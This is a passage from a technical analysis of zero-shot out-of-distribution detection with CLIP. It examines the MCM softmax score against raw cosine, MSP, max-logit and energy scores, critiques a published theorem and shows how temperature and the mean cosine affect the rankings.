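3. Split each difference at the second-highest cosine, so that s_max − s_i becomes (s_max − s_2) + (s_2 − s_i). Over the K − 1 classes other than the best, the terms s_max − s_2 add up to (K − 1)(s_max − s_2). By Assumption 3.1, the terms s_2 − s_i add up to less than (K − 1)δ. The accepted image must therefore satisfy

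   s_max > s_2 − δ + τ(K − 1/λ)/(K − 1)

4. If the right side is at least λ_wo, then s_max exceeds λ_wo and the raw cosine accepts the image too. Solving for τ gives the formula for T.

Approximating the exponentials in step 2 loses little accuracy at τ = 1. With CLIP's usual cosines, x lies between −0.2 and 0, where the error is at most 0.019 per class. The algebra is correct, but the theorem applies in practice only if real images satisfy τ > T.

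### The numerical check

Ming and colleagues checked the condition on ImageNet-100 as ID data and iNaturalist as OOD data. In this test, adding the softmax at τ = 1 lowered FPR95 by 22.6 points. From their charts of the scores they estimated λ_wo at 0.26, δ at 0.03, s_2 at 0.23 and λ at 0.011. With K = 100,

T = 0.011 × 99 × (0.26 + 0.03 − 0.23) / (1.1 − 1) ≈ 0.65

Since τ = 1 is larger than 0.65, they concluded that MCM is provably better than the raw cosine here. In terms of step 3, an OOD image with these values needs a highest cosine above about 0.292 to pass MCM, so it also passes the raw threshold of 0.26.

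The result depends heavily on the third significant digit of λ, however. The denominator Kλ − 1 is a small difference between two nearly equal numbers. If λ is 0.0105 instead of 0.011, the denominator halves and T becomes

0.0105 × 99 × 0.06 / 0.05 ≈ 1.25

which is above the τ = 1 in use. The break-even point is a λ of about 0.0106. This recalculation is not in the 2022 paper, but 0.0105 is close enough to the published estimate of "about 0.011" that reading the chart slightly differently could reverse the conclusion.

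The guarantee would fail at λ = 0.0105 for an image whose highest cosine is 0.255, whose second-highest is 0.23, and whose cosines with all classes except the best average just over 0.20. This image satisfies the assumption with δ = 0.03. Its MCM score is about 0.01056, which is above λ, so MCM accepts it, but the raw cosine rejects it because 0.255 is below the threshold of 0.26.

### The condition has to hold for every OOD image

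T is stated as a constant in the theorem, but it depends on s_2, which differs for each image. The proof compares the detectors one image at a time, so τ has to exceed the T of every OOD image, including those with the lowest s_2. The check used a single value of s_2, 0.23. With the other estimates unchanged, T rises above 1 for any OOD image whose second-highest cosine is below about 0.198. Such images may well occur, since that value is within CLIP's usual range.

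If the theorem's condition fails for 3% of the OOD images, the same proof still shows that MCM's false positive rate is at most 3 percentage points above that of the raw cosine. But Ming and colleagues did not measure how often the condition fails, so their check does not prove that MCM is better on this test. The measured gain of 22.6 points is much stronger evidence. Its size could not have been predicted from the theorem, which does not estimate how large the improvement should be.

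On Oxford-Pet, MCM's average FPR95 is 1.56 points higher than that of the raw cosine. This is consistent with the theorem, but it implies that the theorem's condition fails for at least 1.56% of the OOD images on average.

### Raising the temperature does not guarantee the result

Ming and colleagues say the theorem shows that a moderate temperature makes MCM better than the raw cosine. Choosing a larger τ does not always meet the condition τ > T, because T also depends on τ. The threshold λ has to accept 95% of the ID images, so it changes with τ. As τ grows, all MCM scores move towards 1/K, so Kλ − 1 shrinks and T grows.

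An approximation by De la Jara and colleagues shows how fast this happens. When τ is much larger than the differences between cosines, the MCM score is close to 1/K + g/(Kτ), where g is the image's highest cosine minus its average cosine. For an image at the threshold λ, Kλ − 1 is then about g/τ, so the formula makes T roughly proportional to τ. With the 2022 estimates, T is 0.65 at τ = 1, about 6 at τ = 10 and about 60 at τ = 100.

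The temperature therefore nearly cancels out of the condition. For a long list of classes, what remains is approximately

s_2 − δ > λ_wo − g

where g belongs to an ID image at the MCM threshold. The left side is a lower limit on the average cosine of an OOD image with the classes other than its best match. The right side is roughly the average cosine of an ID image that only just passes both detectors. So the guarantee applies, roughly speaking, when OOD images match the list as a whole more strongly than such borderline ID images do.

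This fits the difference between the ImageNet lists and the single-subject ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a borderline photograph of a dog has a highest cosine of 0.28 and an average of 0.24 over all the breeds, since every breed prompt describes a pet. A landscape might average only 0.17. The condition then fails by a wide margin, and no temperature would make it hold. On a varied list like ImageNet-1k, a photograph of a dog has little in common with most of the classes, so its average may be no higher than a landscape's.

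The theorem gives a correct sufficient condition for the softmax to help, but it doesn't show that the softmax helps on CLIP in general. Users can't check the condition in advance, because s_2 and δ describe OOD images that the detector has not yet seen, so they can't use the theorem to decide whether to apply the softmax to a new list of classes.

### A later theorem and a conflicting experiment

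There appears to be no published critique of Theorem 3.1, but *△Energy* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) offers a rival theorem for a different score. In its simplest form, that score is the change in energy when the highest cosine is set to zero. The paper proves that this score has a false positive rate no higher than MCM's if the highest cosine is at most τ × ln 2.

The proof has a serious limitation because it applies the same threshold λ to two scores whose values differ in size. With 100 classes, τ = 1 and cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, the new score never exceeds about 0.003, so MCM's threshold of 0.011 would reject every image, both ID and OOD. Theorem 3.1 avoids this problem by giving each detector its own threshold, so both can accept 95% of the ID images. Zhu and colleagues also prove that their score ranks an ID image above an OOD image whenever the ID image has the higher maximum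 cosine. The raw cosine already ranks those pairs correctly, so this result does not help with the overlap that motivated the softmax.

An experiment by Galil and colleagues conflicts more directly with the 2022 results. They took OOD images from ImageNet-21K, after removing the ImageNet-1k classes and any broader or narrower versions of them. For each model, they sorted the remaining classes by the model's average confidence on them and formed groups of 1,000 classes at eleven levels of difficulty.

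With the highest raw cosine as its score, the best CLIP model had a higher mean AUROC than 96% of the other models, although it fell below the median at the hardest level. Adding a softmax, a linear probe or both made CLIP's OOD detection "mediocre" but made the score much better at ranking correct ID predictions above incorrect ones. Galil and colleagues suspect that the softmax's scaling disturbs the order of ID and OOD images, whereas Ming and colleagues found that softmax improved their separation on ImageNet-1k.

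The two experiments used different OOD images and perhaps different temperatures. Galil and colleagues followed OpenAI's CLIP code but did not state their softmax τ. If they kept CLIP's native scale, they tested MSP at a τ of about 0.01, where a few close competitors can largely determine the score. MCM at τ = 1 compares the best match with the whole list much more evenly, so a poor result for one need not apply to the other.

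## What the softmax keeps, what it removes, and the role of temperature

MCM depends only on the differences between an image's cosines, not on how high the cosines are. At τ = 1, it ranks images almost exactly by the gap between the highest cosine and the average. At CLIP's native scale, it depends mostly on the gap between the highest cosine and the next highest ones. On lists of similar classes, these two gaps lead to very different error rates.

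### Adding the same amount to every cosine

Suppose that all K cosines of an image rise by the same amount c. Each exponential in the softmax then becomes

exp((s_i + c)/τ) = exp(c/τ) × exp(s_i/τ)

The factor exp(c/τ) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. At any temperature, the MCM score therefore does not depend on c. This property, called shift invariance, is the first half of Proposition 1 in the 2026 preprint by De la Jara and colleagues.

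Adding a constant c to every cosine raises the highest raw cosine by c but leaves the MCM score unchanged. For example, an image with cosines of 0.27, 0.18, 0.17 and 0.18 gets the same MCM score as one with 0.17, 0.08, 0.07 and 0.08. Their highest raw cosines differ by 0.10, half the width of the range in which CLIP's cosines usually lie.

### From the softmax to best minus mean

The second half of Proposition 1 describes what remains when the temperature is high. Let g be the image's highest cosine minus its mean cosine over the K classes. The derivation takes four steps:

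1. Subtract the mean from every cosine, which leaves the score unchanged because of shift invariance. The new values d_i add up to 0, and the largest of them is g.

2. The score is now

   S_MCM = exp(g/τ) / Σ exp(d_i/τ)

3. If τ is much larger than the differences between the cosines, every exponent is close to 0, and e^x is close to 1 + x. The numerator is then about 1 + g/τ. The denominator is about K, because the d_i cancel out in the sum.

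4. Dividing gives

   S_MCM ≈ 1/K + g/(Kτ)

For a given list and temperature, K and τ are the same for every image. Only g varies, so a higher g means a higher score. De la Jara and colleagues call g the sharpness of the match.

The next term of the expansion shows how good the approximation is. If V is the variance of the image's K cosines, then

ln(K × S_MCM) ≈ g/τ − V/(2τ²)

At τ = 1, MCM and sharpness can rank two images in opposite orders only if the images differ less in sharpness than in V/2. When an image's cosines have a standard deviation of 0.03, V/2 is 0.00045, while the sharpness g might be 0.05 or 0.10, so such swaps should be rare. De la Jara and colleagues report that replacing MCM with sharpness changed FPR95 by less than 0.2 points on all their core benchmarks.

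The derivation above shows that the approximation's error is of order R²/(Kτ²), where R is the range of the cosines, so the approximation works for long lists too. The paper's proposition gives the error as order R²/τ², without dividing by K, which is far too loose for a long list. With R = 0.2 and τ = 1, it allows an error of about 0.04, but no MCM score on ImageNet-1k exceeds 0.00122 within CLIP's usual range.

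The formula also makes thresholds easier to interpret. For 100 classes, Ming and colleagues used a threshold of about 0.011. Setting 1/100 + g/100 equal to 0.011 gives g = 0.1, so the detector accepts an image if its best cosine is at least roughly 0.1 above its average cosine.

### Two example images

This example uses four classes and two invented images. Image A is ID and clearly matches one class. Image B is OOD and matches all four fairly well.

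| Image | Cosines | Mean | Highest cosine | Sharpness | MCM at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (ID) | 0.27, 0.18, 0.17, 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.268 |
| B (OOD) | 0.29, 0.27, 0.27, 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.255 |

The raw cosine wrongly ranks B above A, while MCM ranks A above B. The approximation gives 0.25 + 0.07/4 = 0.2675 for A and 0.25 + 0.02/4 = 0.255 for B, so it is accurate to about three decimal places.

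B has a higher raw score than A only because its mean cosine is higher. Lowering all of B's cosines by 0.07 would give it the same mean as A and reduce its highest cosine to 0.22, well below A's 0.27. MCM makes this correction for every image.

This also explains why the softmax helped so much in the 2022 ablation on ImageNet-1k. The highest cosine equals the mean plus the sharpness, and MCM at τ = 1 keeps only the sharpness. The exponentials have very little effect at this temperature, so nearly all of the improvement must come from subtracting each image's mean cosine.

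### Level and sharpness

De la Jara and colleagues describe an image's cosines by their level and sharpness. The level is the highest cosine, which measures how strongly the image matches its best class in absolute terms. The sharpness measures how far that cosine stands out from the others.

An image's level and sharpness can't be worked out from each other. If all of image A's cosines fell by 0.10, its sharpness would stay at 0.07 but its level would drop from 0.27 to 0.17. An image with cosines of 0.27, 0.26, 0.26 and 0.25 has the same level as A but a sharpness of only 0.01. But the two are not fully independent, because raising only the best cosine increases both.

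The preprint illustrates the difference with two real OOD images. A texture image has a high level, but no class stands out. In a street scene with a bus, "truck" stands out clearly, although the image matches even that class unusually weakly. A detector based on sharpness would tend to reject the texture and accept the street scene.

MCM can therefore score an OOD image as high as a good ID image if the OOD image matches all classes very weakly but one slightly better than the rest. This systematic error matters most where the overall level of the similarities is the better signal, as it is for the bird species of CUB-200.

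### Other measures of unevenness

Three alternative scores that measure how uneven the cosines are did far worse than MCM when Ming and colleagues tested them on ImageNet-1k, using CLIP-B/16 and the older OOD suite. The gap between the two highest cosines had an FPR95 more than twice that of MCM. The variance of the cosines had an average FPR95 of 78.11%, and the negative entropy of the softmax output had an average of 92.37%.

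Variance does poorly because, on a list of 1,000 classes, the best match hardly affects it. One class that stands 0.1 above all the others adds only about 0.1²/1,000 = 0.00001 to the variance. If the remaining cosines have a standard deviation of 0.03, they contribute about 0.0009, or ninety times as much. The variance therefore mostly reflects how the 999 wrong classes differ among themselves, whereas the sharpness includes almost all of the best class's lead.

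The result for entropy is harder to explain. The same expansion implies that negative entropy at τ = 1 should rank images almost exactly as variance does, but the two results differ by 14 points. Ming and colleagues may have computed the entropy at another temperature, or rounding may have affected it.

### Where image-wide offsets might come from

The example of A and B assumes that some images have higher cosines than others with the whole list. A short calculation shows what such an offset means geometrically. Each cosine is the dot product of the image embedding z with a prompt embedding t_i, so the mean cosine is

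(1/K) Σ z · t_i = z · m

where m is the average of the K prompt embeddings. An image has a high mean cosine if its embedding points in a similar direction to the average prompt. Subtracting m from every prompt embedding before taking the dot products would leave the MCM score unchanged.

It is less clear why images differ in this respect, and the explanations that follow are conjecture. The wording of the prompts may be one reason. If every prompt begins with "this is a photo of a", the average prompt probably represents something like "photograph", so an ordinary photograph might have higher cosines with the entire list than a line drawing or a satellite image would.

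The subject of the list may matter too. The average of 200 bird prompts presumably represents "bird" quite well, so any photograph of a bird should have a high mean cosine with them. The offset is then useful because it separates birds from everything else. The 1,000 ImageNet prompts are varied and have no common subject, so a high mean is much weaker evidence that the image belongs to one of the classes.

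The position of the image embedding could also matter. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* describes embeddings that are not centred on the origin. In that geometry, an image with generic content might lie close to the average embedding and match many prompts moderately well.

The modality gap, the tendency of CLIP's image and text embeddings to occupy separate regions, could also explain why B has a higher mean than A, but only if the gap varies from image to image. A gap that is the same for all images would shift every image's cosines by the same amount, so neither the raw cosine nor MCM would rank the images differently.

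### What changes as the temperature falls

Shift invariance holds at every temperature, but the approximation by sharpness requires τ to be much larger than the differences between the cosines. These differences are usually at most 0.2, so the condition holds reasonably well at τ = 1. It does not hold at CLIP's native scale, where τ is 0.01 and a difference of 0.2 is twenty times larger than τ.

To see what the score measures at a low temperature, rewrite it as

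1/S_MCM − 1 = Σ exp(−(s_max − s_j)/τ)

where the sum runs over the K − 1 classes other than the best. Each class contributes a term that lowers the score, and the size of the term depends on how far the class trails the best match:

| Distance behind the best cosine | Contribution at τ = 1 | Contribution at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.368 |
| 0.05 | 0.951 | 0.007 |
| 0.10 | 0.905 | 0.00005 |

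At τ = 1, all the classes contribute nearly equally to the softmax denominator, so the score compares the best match with the list as a whole. At τ = 0.01, one class that trails the best match by 0.01 adds about eight times as much to the denominator as 999 classes that each trail by 0.10 combined. As τ falls further toward zero, the second-best class outweighs all the others that trail the best match, and the ranking of images approaches their ranking by the margin between the two highest cosines.

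Image A still scores higher than image B at the native scale. A's margin of 0.09 gives a score of 0.9997, and B's margin of 0.02 gives 0.776. These scores look much more like confident probabilities than 0.268 and 0.255 do, but B's score is high for an image that shows none of the four classes.

The order can also reverse. Suppose the list is two similar gull species, a hummingbird and a woodpecker. Image C is ID and shows a gull. Its invented cosines are 0.30 and 0.29 for the two gulls and 0.20 and 0.19 for the other birds. Image D is an OOD landscape with invented cosines of 0.21, 0.18, 0.17 and 0.18.

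| τ | A (ID) | B (OOD) | C (ID) | D (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.268 | 0.255 | 0.264 | 0.256 |
| 0.1 | 0.459 | 0.302 | 0.384 | 0.317 |
| 0.01 | 0.9997 | 0.776 | 0.731 | 0.895 |

At τ = 1 and τ = 0.1, both ID images score above both OOD images. At τ = 0.01, C (the gull) has the lowest score of the four, so any threshold that accepts it also accepts both OOD images. The gull matches two classes almost equally well, which lowers its score more than matching all four classes weakly lowers the landscape's. C and D swap ranks at τ ≈ 0.021.

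### MSP and MCM on thirteen lists of classes

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) on CLIP uses the same formula as MCM but keeps CLIP's native scale, so comparing the two measures the effect of temperature alone. De la Jara and colleagues ran both on CLIP-B/16 with all available test images. The table gives FPR95 in percent.

| ID dataset | What the classes are | MSP (τ ≈ 0.01) | MCM (τ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
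| CUB-200 | Bird species | 79.0 | 26.1 |
| Oxford Pets | Cat and dog breeds | 37.8 | 7.5 |
| Food-101 | Dishes | 20.8 | 8.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Everyday objects and animals | 26.0 | 19.3 |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 37.3 | 31.5 |
| ImageNet-1k | Varied objects and animals | 66.4 | 60.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Everyday objects and animals | 86.9 | 82.8 |
| Pascal VOC | Common objects | 47.5 | 44.6 |
| ImageNet-200 | Subset of ImageNet-1k | 36.3 | 34.8 |
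| DTD | Textures | 83.3 | 83.4 |
| DomainNet | Objects in six visual styles | 90.0 | 90.3 |
| EuroSAT | Land use in satellite images | 99.2 | 99.6 |
| Caltech-101 | Varied objects | 32.6 | 37.5 |

MCM did better on average, with 48.2% against 57.2%, but about four-fifths of that advantage came from three lists of similar classes (birds, pets and dishes). On the other ten lists, the two scores differed by 2.1 points on average. Both detectors accepted more than 80% of the OOD images on textures, DomainNet and satellite images, so the choice of temperature made no practical difference.

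MSP's error rate on Caltech-101 was 4.9 points lower than MCM's. Their AUROCs were almost equal, at 91.2% for MSP and 91.1% for MCM, so the difference comes from the ID images near the threshold, not from a generally better ranking. On CUB-200, MCM's advantage is as clear in AUROC as in error rate, at 94.1% against 68.1% for MSP.

For the ImageNet, CIFAR and MNIST lists, the researchers used the standard OpenOOD sets as OOD images. The other lists shared a pool of OOD images originally collected for ImageNet, and the researchers did not remove pictures whose classes overlap with the new ID list. Some of the "OOD" images for CUB-200 may therefore show bird species on the ID list. This could raise the error rates of both scores, but it seems unlikely to explain the 53-point gap between them.

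The preprint is also inconsistent about MSP. One plot caption equates MSP with MCM, but the appendix defines MSP at the native scale and reports the different results above. The main text groups the two as scores that preserve sharpness, which is accurate for MCM at τ = 1. It is true of MSP only in the loose sense that both scores ignore image-wide offsets, because the native temperature is far too low for the expansion in Proposition 1.

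### Why MSP fails on lists of similar classes

CUB-200 contains many species that even people find hard to tell apart. A photograph of one gull often has nearly the same cosine similarity with several gull prompts. These close scores make it hard to name the species, but they're no reason to doubt that the picture shows one of the listed birds. MSP doesn't separate uncertainty about which listed species is shown from uncertainty about whether any of them is.

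The effect can be large. Suppose there are 200 classes, and an ID image has a cosine of 0.30 with its own class and 0.20 with each of the other 199. Its sharpness is 0.0995 and its MSP is 0.991. If nine of those 199 classes are similar species that also have cosines of 0.30, sharpness falls only to 0.095, because nine classes out of 200 hardly change the mean. MSP falls to 0.10, because the softmax divides almost all the probability equally among ten classes. An OOD image that matches one bird species slightly better than the rest could easily have a higher MSP.

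FPR95 makes the problem worse because its threshold has to be low enough to accept most of the ID images with near-ties. On a list where near-ties are common, a threshold that low also accepts a large share of the OOD images.

ImageNet-1k also contains groups of similar classes, including many dog breeds, but its gap between MSP and MCM is only 5.7 points. Most of its classes are not in such a group, so near-ties probably affect fewer ID images. MCM also does poorly on ImageNet-1k, particularly with OOD images that are close in meaning to the ID classes, which leaves less room for MSP to be worse.

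An earlier study found the same pattern with different OOD images. Ming and Li (2023), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?*, tested CLIP-B/16 on the older OOD suite. Without any fine-tuning, the average FPR95 was:

| ID dataset | MSP (%) | MCM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford-Cars | 14.60 | 0.11 |
| Oxford-Pets | 28.00 | 3.02 |
| Food-101 | 14.07 | 3.03 |
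| Caltech-101 | 17.88 | 15.28 |

The gap is again large on the three single-subject lists and small on Caltech-101. This time MCM was slightly better on Caltech-101, so neither score has a reliable advantage there. The OOD images in this study are mostly plants, scenes and surface patterns, so overlapping classes cannot be the main cause of the gap on cars and pets.

Fine-tuning did not remove the problem. Ming and Li used CoOp, which replaces the words "a photo of a" with vectors learned from a few labelled images (here 16 per class). On Food-101, CoOp raised MSP's FPR95 from 14.07% to 23.23% but lowered MCM's from 3.03% to 2.71%. On Caltech-101, it raised MSP's from 17.88% to 26.66% and lowered MCM's from 15.28% to 6.41%. A user who looked only at MSP would conclude that the learned prompts had made OOD detection worse, even though MCM, computed from the same cosines, had improved.

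These results make it more plausible that Galil and colleagues found the softmax harmful on CLIP because they used a low temperature, though the temperature they used is unknown.

### Does the temperature need tuning?

Ming and colleagues found MCM insensitive to temperature. On ImageNet-100 against iNaturalist, τ = 10 gave a similar FPR95 to τ = 1, and they report similar performance for any τ from 0.5 to 100.

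The expansion explains why. Multiplying ln(K × S_MCM) by τ, which doesn't affect the ranking, gives approximately

g − V/(2τ)

As τ grows, the second term shrinks toward zero and the ranking approaches a ranking by sharpness alone. If the cosines have a standard deviation of 0.03, this term is 0.0009 at τ = 0.5 and 0.0000045 at τ = 100. Both values are tiny compared with the 0.05 difference in sharpness between images A and B. Raising the temperature above about 0.5 therefore changes the size of the scores but hardly changes their order.

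By the same argument, the insensitivity to temperature ends as τ falls. At τ = 0.1, the second term has grown to 0.0045, and at still lower temperatures the expansion fails. The 53-point gap on CUB-200 between τ = 0.01 and τ = 1 shows how much temperature can matter outside the range Ming and colleagues described.

Ming and Li, who both worked on the 2022 paper, later wrote that τ "needs to be tuned on the downstream dataset". Ju, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also say in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* that its value depends on the dataset, although they chose MCM partly because it needs no complex tuning. Ming and Li compare MCM with MSP and show that the native temperature does worse, but they don't compare different values of τ for MCM itself. Ju and colleagues report no comparison of temperatures. Neither paper therefore provides evidence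 against the 2022 paper's finding that MCM is insensitive to τ between 0.5 and 100.

In the medical study, the choice could not even have affected the results for standard MCM. Each of its ID lists has only two classes, such as "normal" and "diabetic retinopathy" for photographs of the retina. With two classes, the score is

S_MCM = 1 / [1 + exp(−(s_max − s_2)/τ)]

With two classes, the MCM score rises with the margin between the two cosines at every temperature, so changing τ never changes the ranking. Sharpness is exactly half the margin. Using a model built for ophthalmology, Ju and colleagues measured an AUROC of 53.9% for MCM, barely above chance, when the OOD images showed other eye diseases. No other value of τ would have improved that result.

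Part of the apparent disagreement may come from notation. Ming and Li give CLIP's default temperature as 100, but this number multiplies the cosines, which is equivalent to dividing them by a τ of 0.01. The 2022 paper divides by τ, so τ = 100 makes the softmax almost flat. Anyone who copies the value 100 from one paper into the other's formula would get an almost flat softmax instead of a sharp one, or the reverse.

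A temperature between 0.01 and 0.5 could work better than τ = 1 on lists such as Caltech-101, where MSP and MCM are close. Across this range, the score changes gradually from comparing the best match with the next-best matches to comparing it with the whole list. None of these papers reports a systematic sweep of the range. But finding the best value requires OOD images to measure the error rate on, and a user of a zero-shot detector normally has none. Tuning on the OOD test images would make the published results better than the detector's performance in use.

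Without OOD images to tune τ on, τ = 1 is a sensible default, and there is little reason to go higher. Very high temperatures squeeze the scores closer together, which can cause numerical problems. With 1,000 classes and cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, the standard 16-bit number format can represent only about 230 different MCM scores at τ = 1 and two or three at τ = 100, so many images would tie. Calculating the scores in 32-bit precision avoids these ties, as does skipping the softmax and subtracting the mean cosine from the highest one.

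## Max-logit and energy scores on the same similarities

The max-logit and energy scores use the same K cosines as MCM, but they also depend on how high those cosines are, which the softmax removes. Both need only the class prompts and the frozen model. With log as the natural logarithm, their formulas are

S_max = max_i s_i

S_energy = τ log [exp(s_1/τ) + … + exp(s_K/τ)]

For both scores, a higher value means the image is more ID-like. Some papers define energy with a minus sign in front, so ID images get lower values.

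### Max-logit on CLIP is the highest raw cosine

CLIP multiplies every cosine by the same constant to get its logits, so the highest logit and the highest cosine rank images in the same order. The 2022 experiment that removed the softmax from MCM therefore tested max-logit, although Ming and colleagues did not use that name. Ming and Li call the same score maximum similarity.

On an ordinary classifier, the highest logit and the highest cosine can rank images differently. The last layer of such a classifier has a weight vector w_i and a bias b_i for each class. If z is the image embedding and θ_i is the angle between z and w_i, the logit is

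w_i · z + b_i = |w_i| × |z| × cos θ_i + b_i

The embedding length |z| varies from image to image. With weight vectors of length 1 and no biases, an embedding of length 12 at a cosine of 0.5 has a logit of 6, while one of length 8 at a cosine of 0.7 has a logit of 5.6. CLIP divides each embedding by its length before comparing it with the prompts, so only the cosine is left. A good result for max-logit on an ordinary classifier may depend partly on embedding length, in which case it would not carry over to CLIP.

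### An identity that links the three scores

Taking the logarithm of the MCM score and multiplying it by τ gives

τ log S_MCM = s_max − τ log Σ exp(s_j/τ) = S_max − S_energy

This holds exactly for every image and temperature, as long as MCM and energy use the same τ. At CLIP's native scale, S_MCM in this formula is MSP.

Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, derive the same relation for ordinary ImageNet classifiers at τ = 1. They note that max-logit uses only the best class, whereas high logits for the other classes raise the energy score and lower the MSP score.

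In the earlier example, an image matches ten of 200 bird species equally well. These ties reduced MSP to 0.10, but they raise the energy score at τ = 0.01 from 0.30 to 0.323. Energy therefore avoids the problem that makes MSP fail on lists of similar classes.

An OOD image can also get the same bonus. For example, with 1,000 classes, an ID image might have a cosine of 0.28 with its own class and 0.18 with each of the others, while an OOD image has a cosine of 0.25 with 50 classes and 0.15 with the rest. Max-logit correctly ranks the ID image higher, at 0.28 against 0.25, but energy at τ = 0.01 wrongly ranks the OOD image higher, at 0.289 against 0.280.

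### What energy measures at different temperatures

At a high temperature, the energy score is almost the average cosine. Expanding the exponentials as for the MCM score gives

S_energy ≈ τ log K + m + V/(2τ)

where m is the mean and V the variance of the image's cosines. The first term is the same for every image, and the last is tiny at τ = 1, so the ranking depends almost entirely on m. De la Jara and colleagues give this expansion for τ = 1 and report that energy closely matched the mean cosine in their experiments.

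At a low temperature, energy approaches max-logit instead. The sum inside the logarithm contains exp(s_max/τ) and K − 1 other positive terms, none of them larger. It therefore lies between exp(s_max/τ) and K times that value, which means that

s_max ≤ S_energy ≤ s_max + τ log K

For 1,000 classes at τ = 0.01, the energy score's upper limit is 0.069 above the highest cosine, and an image reaches it only if all its cosines are equal. This gap is about a third of the range in which CLIP's cosines usually lie, so energy at the native scale can rank images quite differently from max-logit when the class list is long. With ten classes, the gap shrinks to 0.023. With 1,000 classes at τ = 1, it is 6.9, which is far too wide to constrain the ranking.

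"Energy on CLIP" can therefore mean a score close to the mean cosine or one close to the highest cosine, even when the temperature is given as 1. Applying the formula with τ = 1 to the cosines themselves gives almost the mean. CLIP's logits are the cosines multiplied by 100, so applying it with τ = 1 to the logits ranks images the same way as energy at τ = 0.01 in the notation used here, which is close to ranking them by the highest cosine.

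### Two published energy results that do not agree

The choice of scale probably explains a large disagreement between two studies of zero-shot CLIP-B/16. Both used Caltech-101 as ID data.

| Study | τ for energy | Max-logit FPR95 (%) | Max-logit AUROC (%) | Energy FPR95 (%) | Energy AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ming and Li | not stated | 37.96 | 92.76 | 58.61 | 88.44 |
| De la Jara and colleagues | 1, on cosines | 45.5 | 88.3 | 95.1 | 49.1 |

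The studies used different OOD images, but this alone is unlikely to explain the 39-point gap between their energy AUROCs, since their max-logit AUROCs differ by less than 5 points. An energy score at or near the native scale would stay fairly close to max-logit, as Ming and Li's does. De la Jara and colleagues' energy score is at chance, as expected if the mean cosine carries no information on a varied list.

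The 2026 preprint's energy score appears as "native-scale" in one caption. This label seems to be a slip, because τ = 1 in the results table, the formula uses plain cosines, and the score behaves like the mean.

On ImageNet-1k, De la Jara and colleagues measured an AUROC of 76.9% for max-logit and 41.2% for energy. Energy's value is below 50% because the OOD images tended to have a higher mean cosine with the 1,000 class prompts than the ID images did. The mean is therefore slightly misleading for these classes, and subtracting it, as MCM does at τ = 1, should help. The experiment did not test energy at the native scale, so the result should not count against energy there.

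### A bird and a car

Subtracting the mean can worsen OOD detection when the classes on the list are similar. In an invented example, the list has four bird species. An ID photograph of a bird has cosines of 0.32, 0.28, 0.27 and 0.25 with the four classes, and an OOD photograph of a car has cosines of 0.20, 0.14, 0.13 and 0.13.

| Score | Bird (ID) | Car (OOD) | Correct order? |
|---|---|---|---|
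| Max-logit | 0.320 | 0.200 | yes |
| Energy, τ = 1 | 1.667 | 1.537 | yes |
| Energy, τ = 0.01 | 0.3203 | 0.2000 | yes |
| MCM, τ = 1 | 0.260 | 0.263 | no |
| MSP, τ = 0.01 | 0.975 | 0.996 | no |

The bird matches every prompt on the list better than the car matches any of them. MCM still scores the car higher, because the car's best match is 0.05 above its average match and the bird's is only 0.04 above. The bird's scores at τ = 1 satisfy the identity, since the logarithm of 0.260 and 0.320 − 1.667 are both about −1.347.

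An image's highest cosine is its mean cosine plus its sharpness. The next table splits the difference in highest cosine between the ID and OOD images into these two parts. It covers the bird and the car, as well as images A and B from the earlier example, where MCM was right and the raw cosine was wrong.

| ID image minus OOD image | Difference in mean cosine | Difference in sharpness | Difference in highest cosine |
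|---|---|---|---|
| Bird minus car | +0.13 | −0.01 | +0.12 |
| A minus B | −0.07 | +0.05 | −0.02 |

Energy at τ = 1 ranks each pair of images by the difference in mean cosine, MCM by the difference in sharpness, and max-logit by the sum of the two differences. This equal weighting works when the mean is informative but fails when an OOD image's mean is high enough to outweigh its lack of sharpness.

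Lists of similar classes tend to produce the first pattern. Any bird photograph has a high mean cosine with the bird prompts, but the correct prompt scores only slightly higher than those of similar species. A photograph of a car has a low cosine with every bird prompt, but one prompt may still score slightly higher than the rest, perhaps because of the background or a word in the class name. MCM then scores both images by these small leads, although the car's is accidental, and discards the difference of 0.13 that clearly separates the two images.

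The bird species of CUB-200 show this on real images. De la Jara and colleagues measured an AUROC of 93.7% for energy at τ = 1 and 94.1% for MCM, so the mean and the sharpness were about equally useful. Max-logit, which adds the two, reached 98.7%. Their errors must therefore be partly different, and a user with such a list benefits from keeping both.

### "Energy (CLIP-B)" in the 2022 paper is not a zero-shot score

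In the comparison of MCM with trained detectors on ImageNet-1k, Ming and colleagues label the best CLIP-B/16 result "Energy (CLIP-B)". This result comes from the linear probe, which doesn't use the text prompts, so it provides very little evidence about how well energy works on CLIP's cosine similarities.

The trained layer's logits are spread much more widely than cosines. At τ = 1, the energy of logits such as 14, 9 and 8 is 14.01, almost exactly the highest logit. The same formula with the same τ gives nearly the mean for cosines.

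Training also affects the mean logit. For one training image with embedding z, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weight vector w_i is

(p_i − y_i) z

where p_i is the softmax probability of class i, and y_i is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The probabilities add up to 1 and so do the y_i, so the K gradients add up to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of the weight vectors, and the same argument applies to the biases. If the layer starts with all weights at zero, every image has the same mean logit, and max-logit ranks images exactly by sharpness. Random starting weights or an optimiser that rescales each step separately would make this only approximately true.

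The linear layer therefore has little or none of the image-wide offset that hurts max-logit on ImageNet's class prompts, so its good result with the energy score is not evidence that the absolute level of CLIP's cosine similarities is a useful signal on ImageNet-1k.

Energy doesn't always beat MSP on a trained layer either. Ming and Li trained one on CLIP's image embeddings with 16 labelled pictures for each Caltech-101 class. Energy had an average FPR95 of 21.37% on the older OOD suite, and MSP had 14.04%. They attribute the weak results of such layers to overfitting on the few training pictures, though this doesn't explain why energy did worse than MSP.

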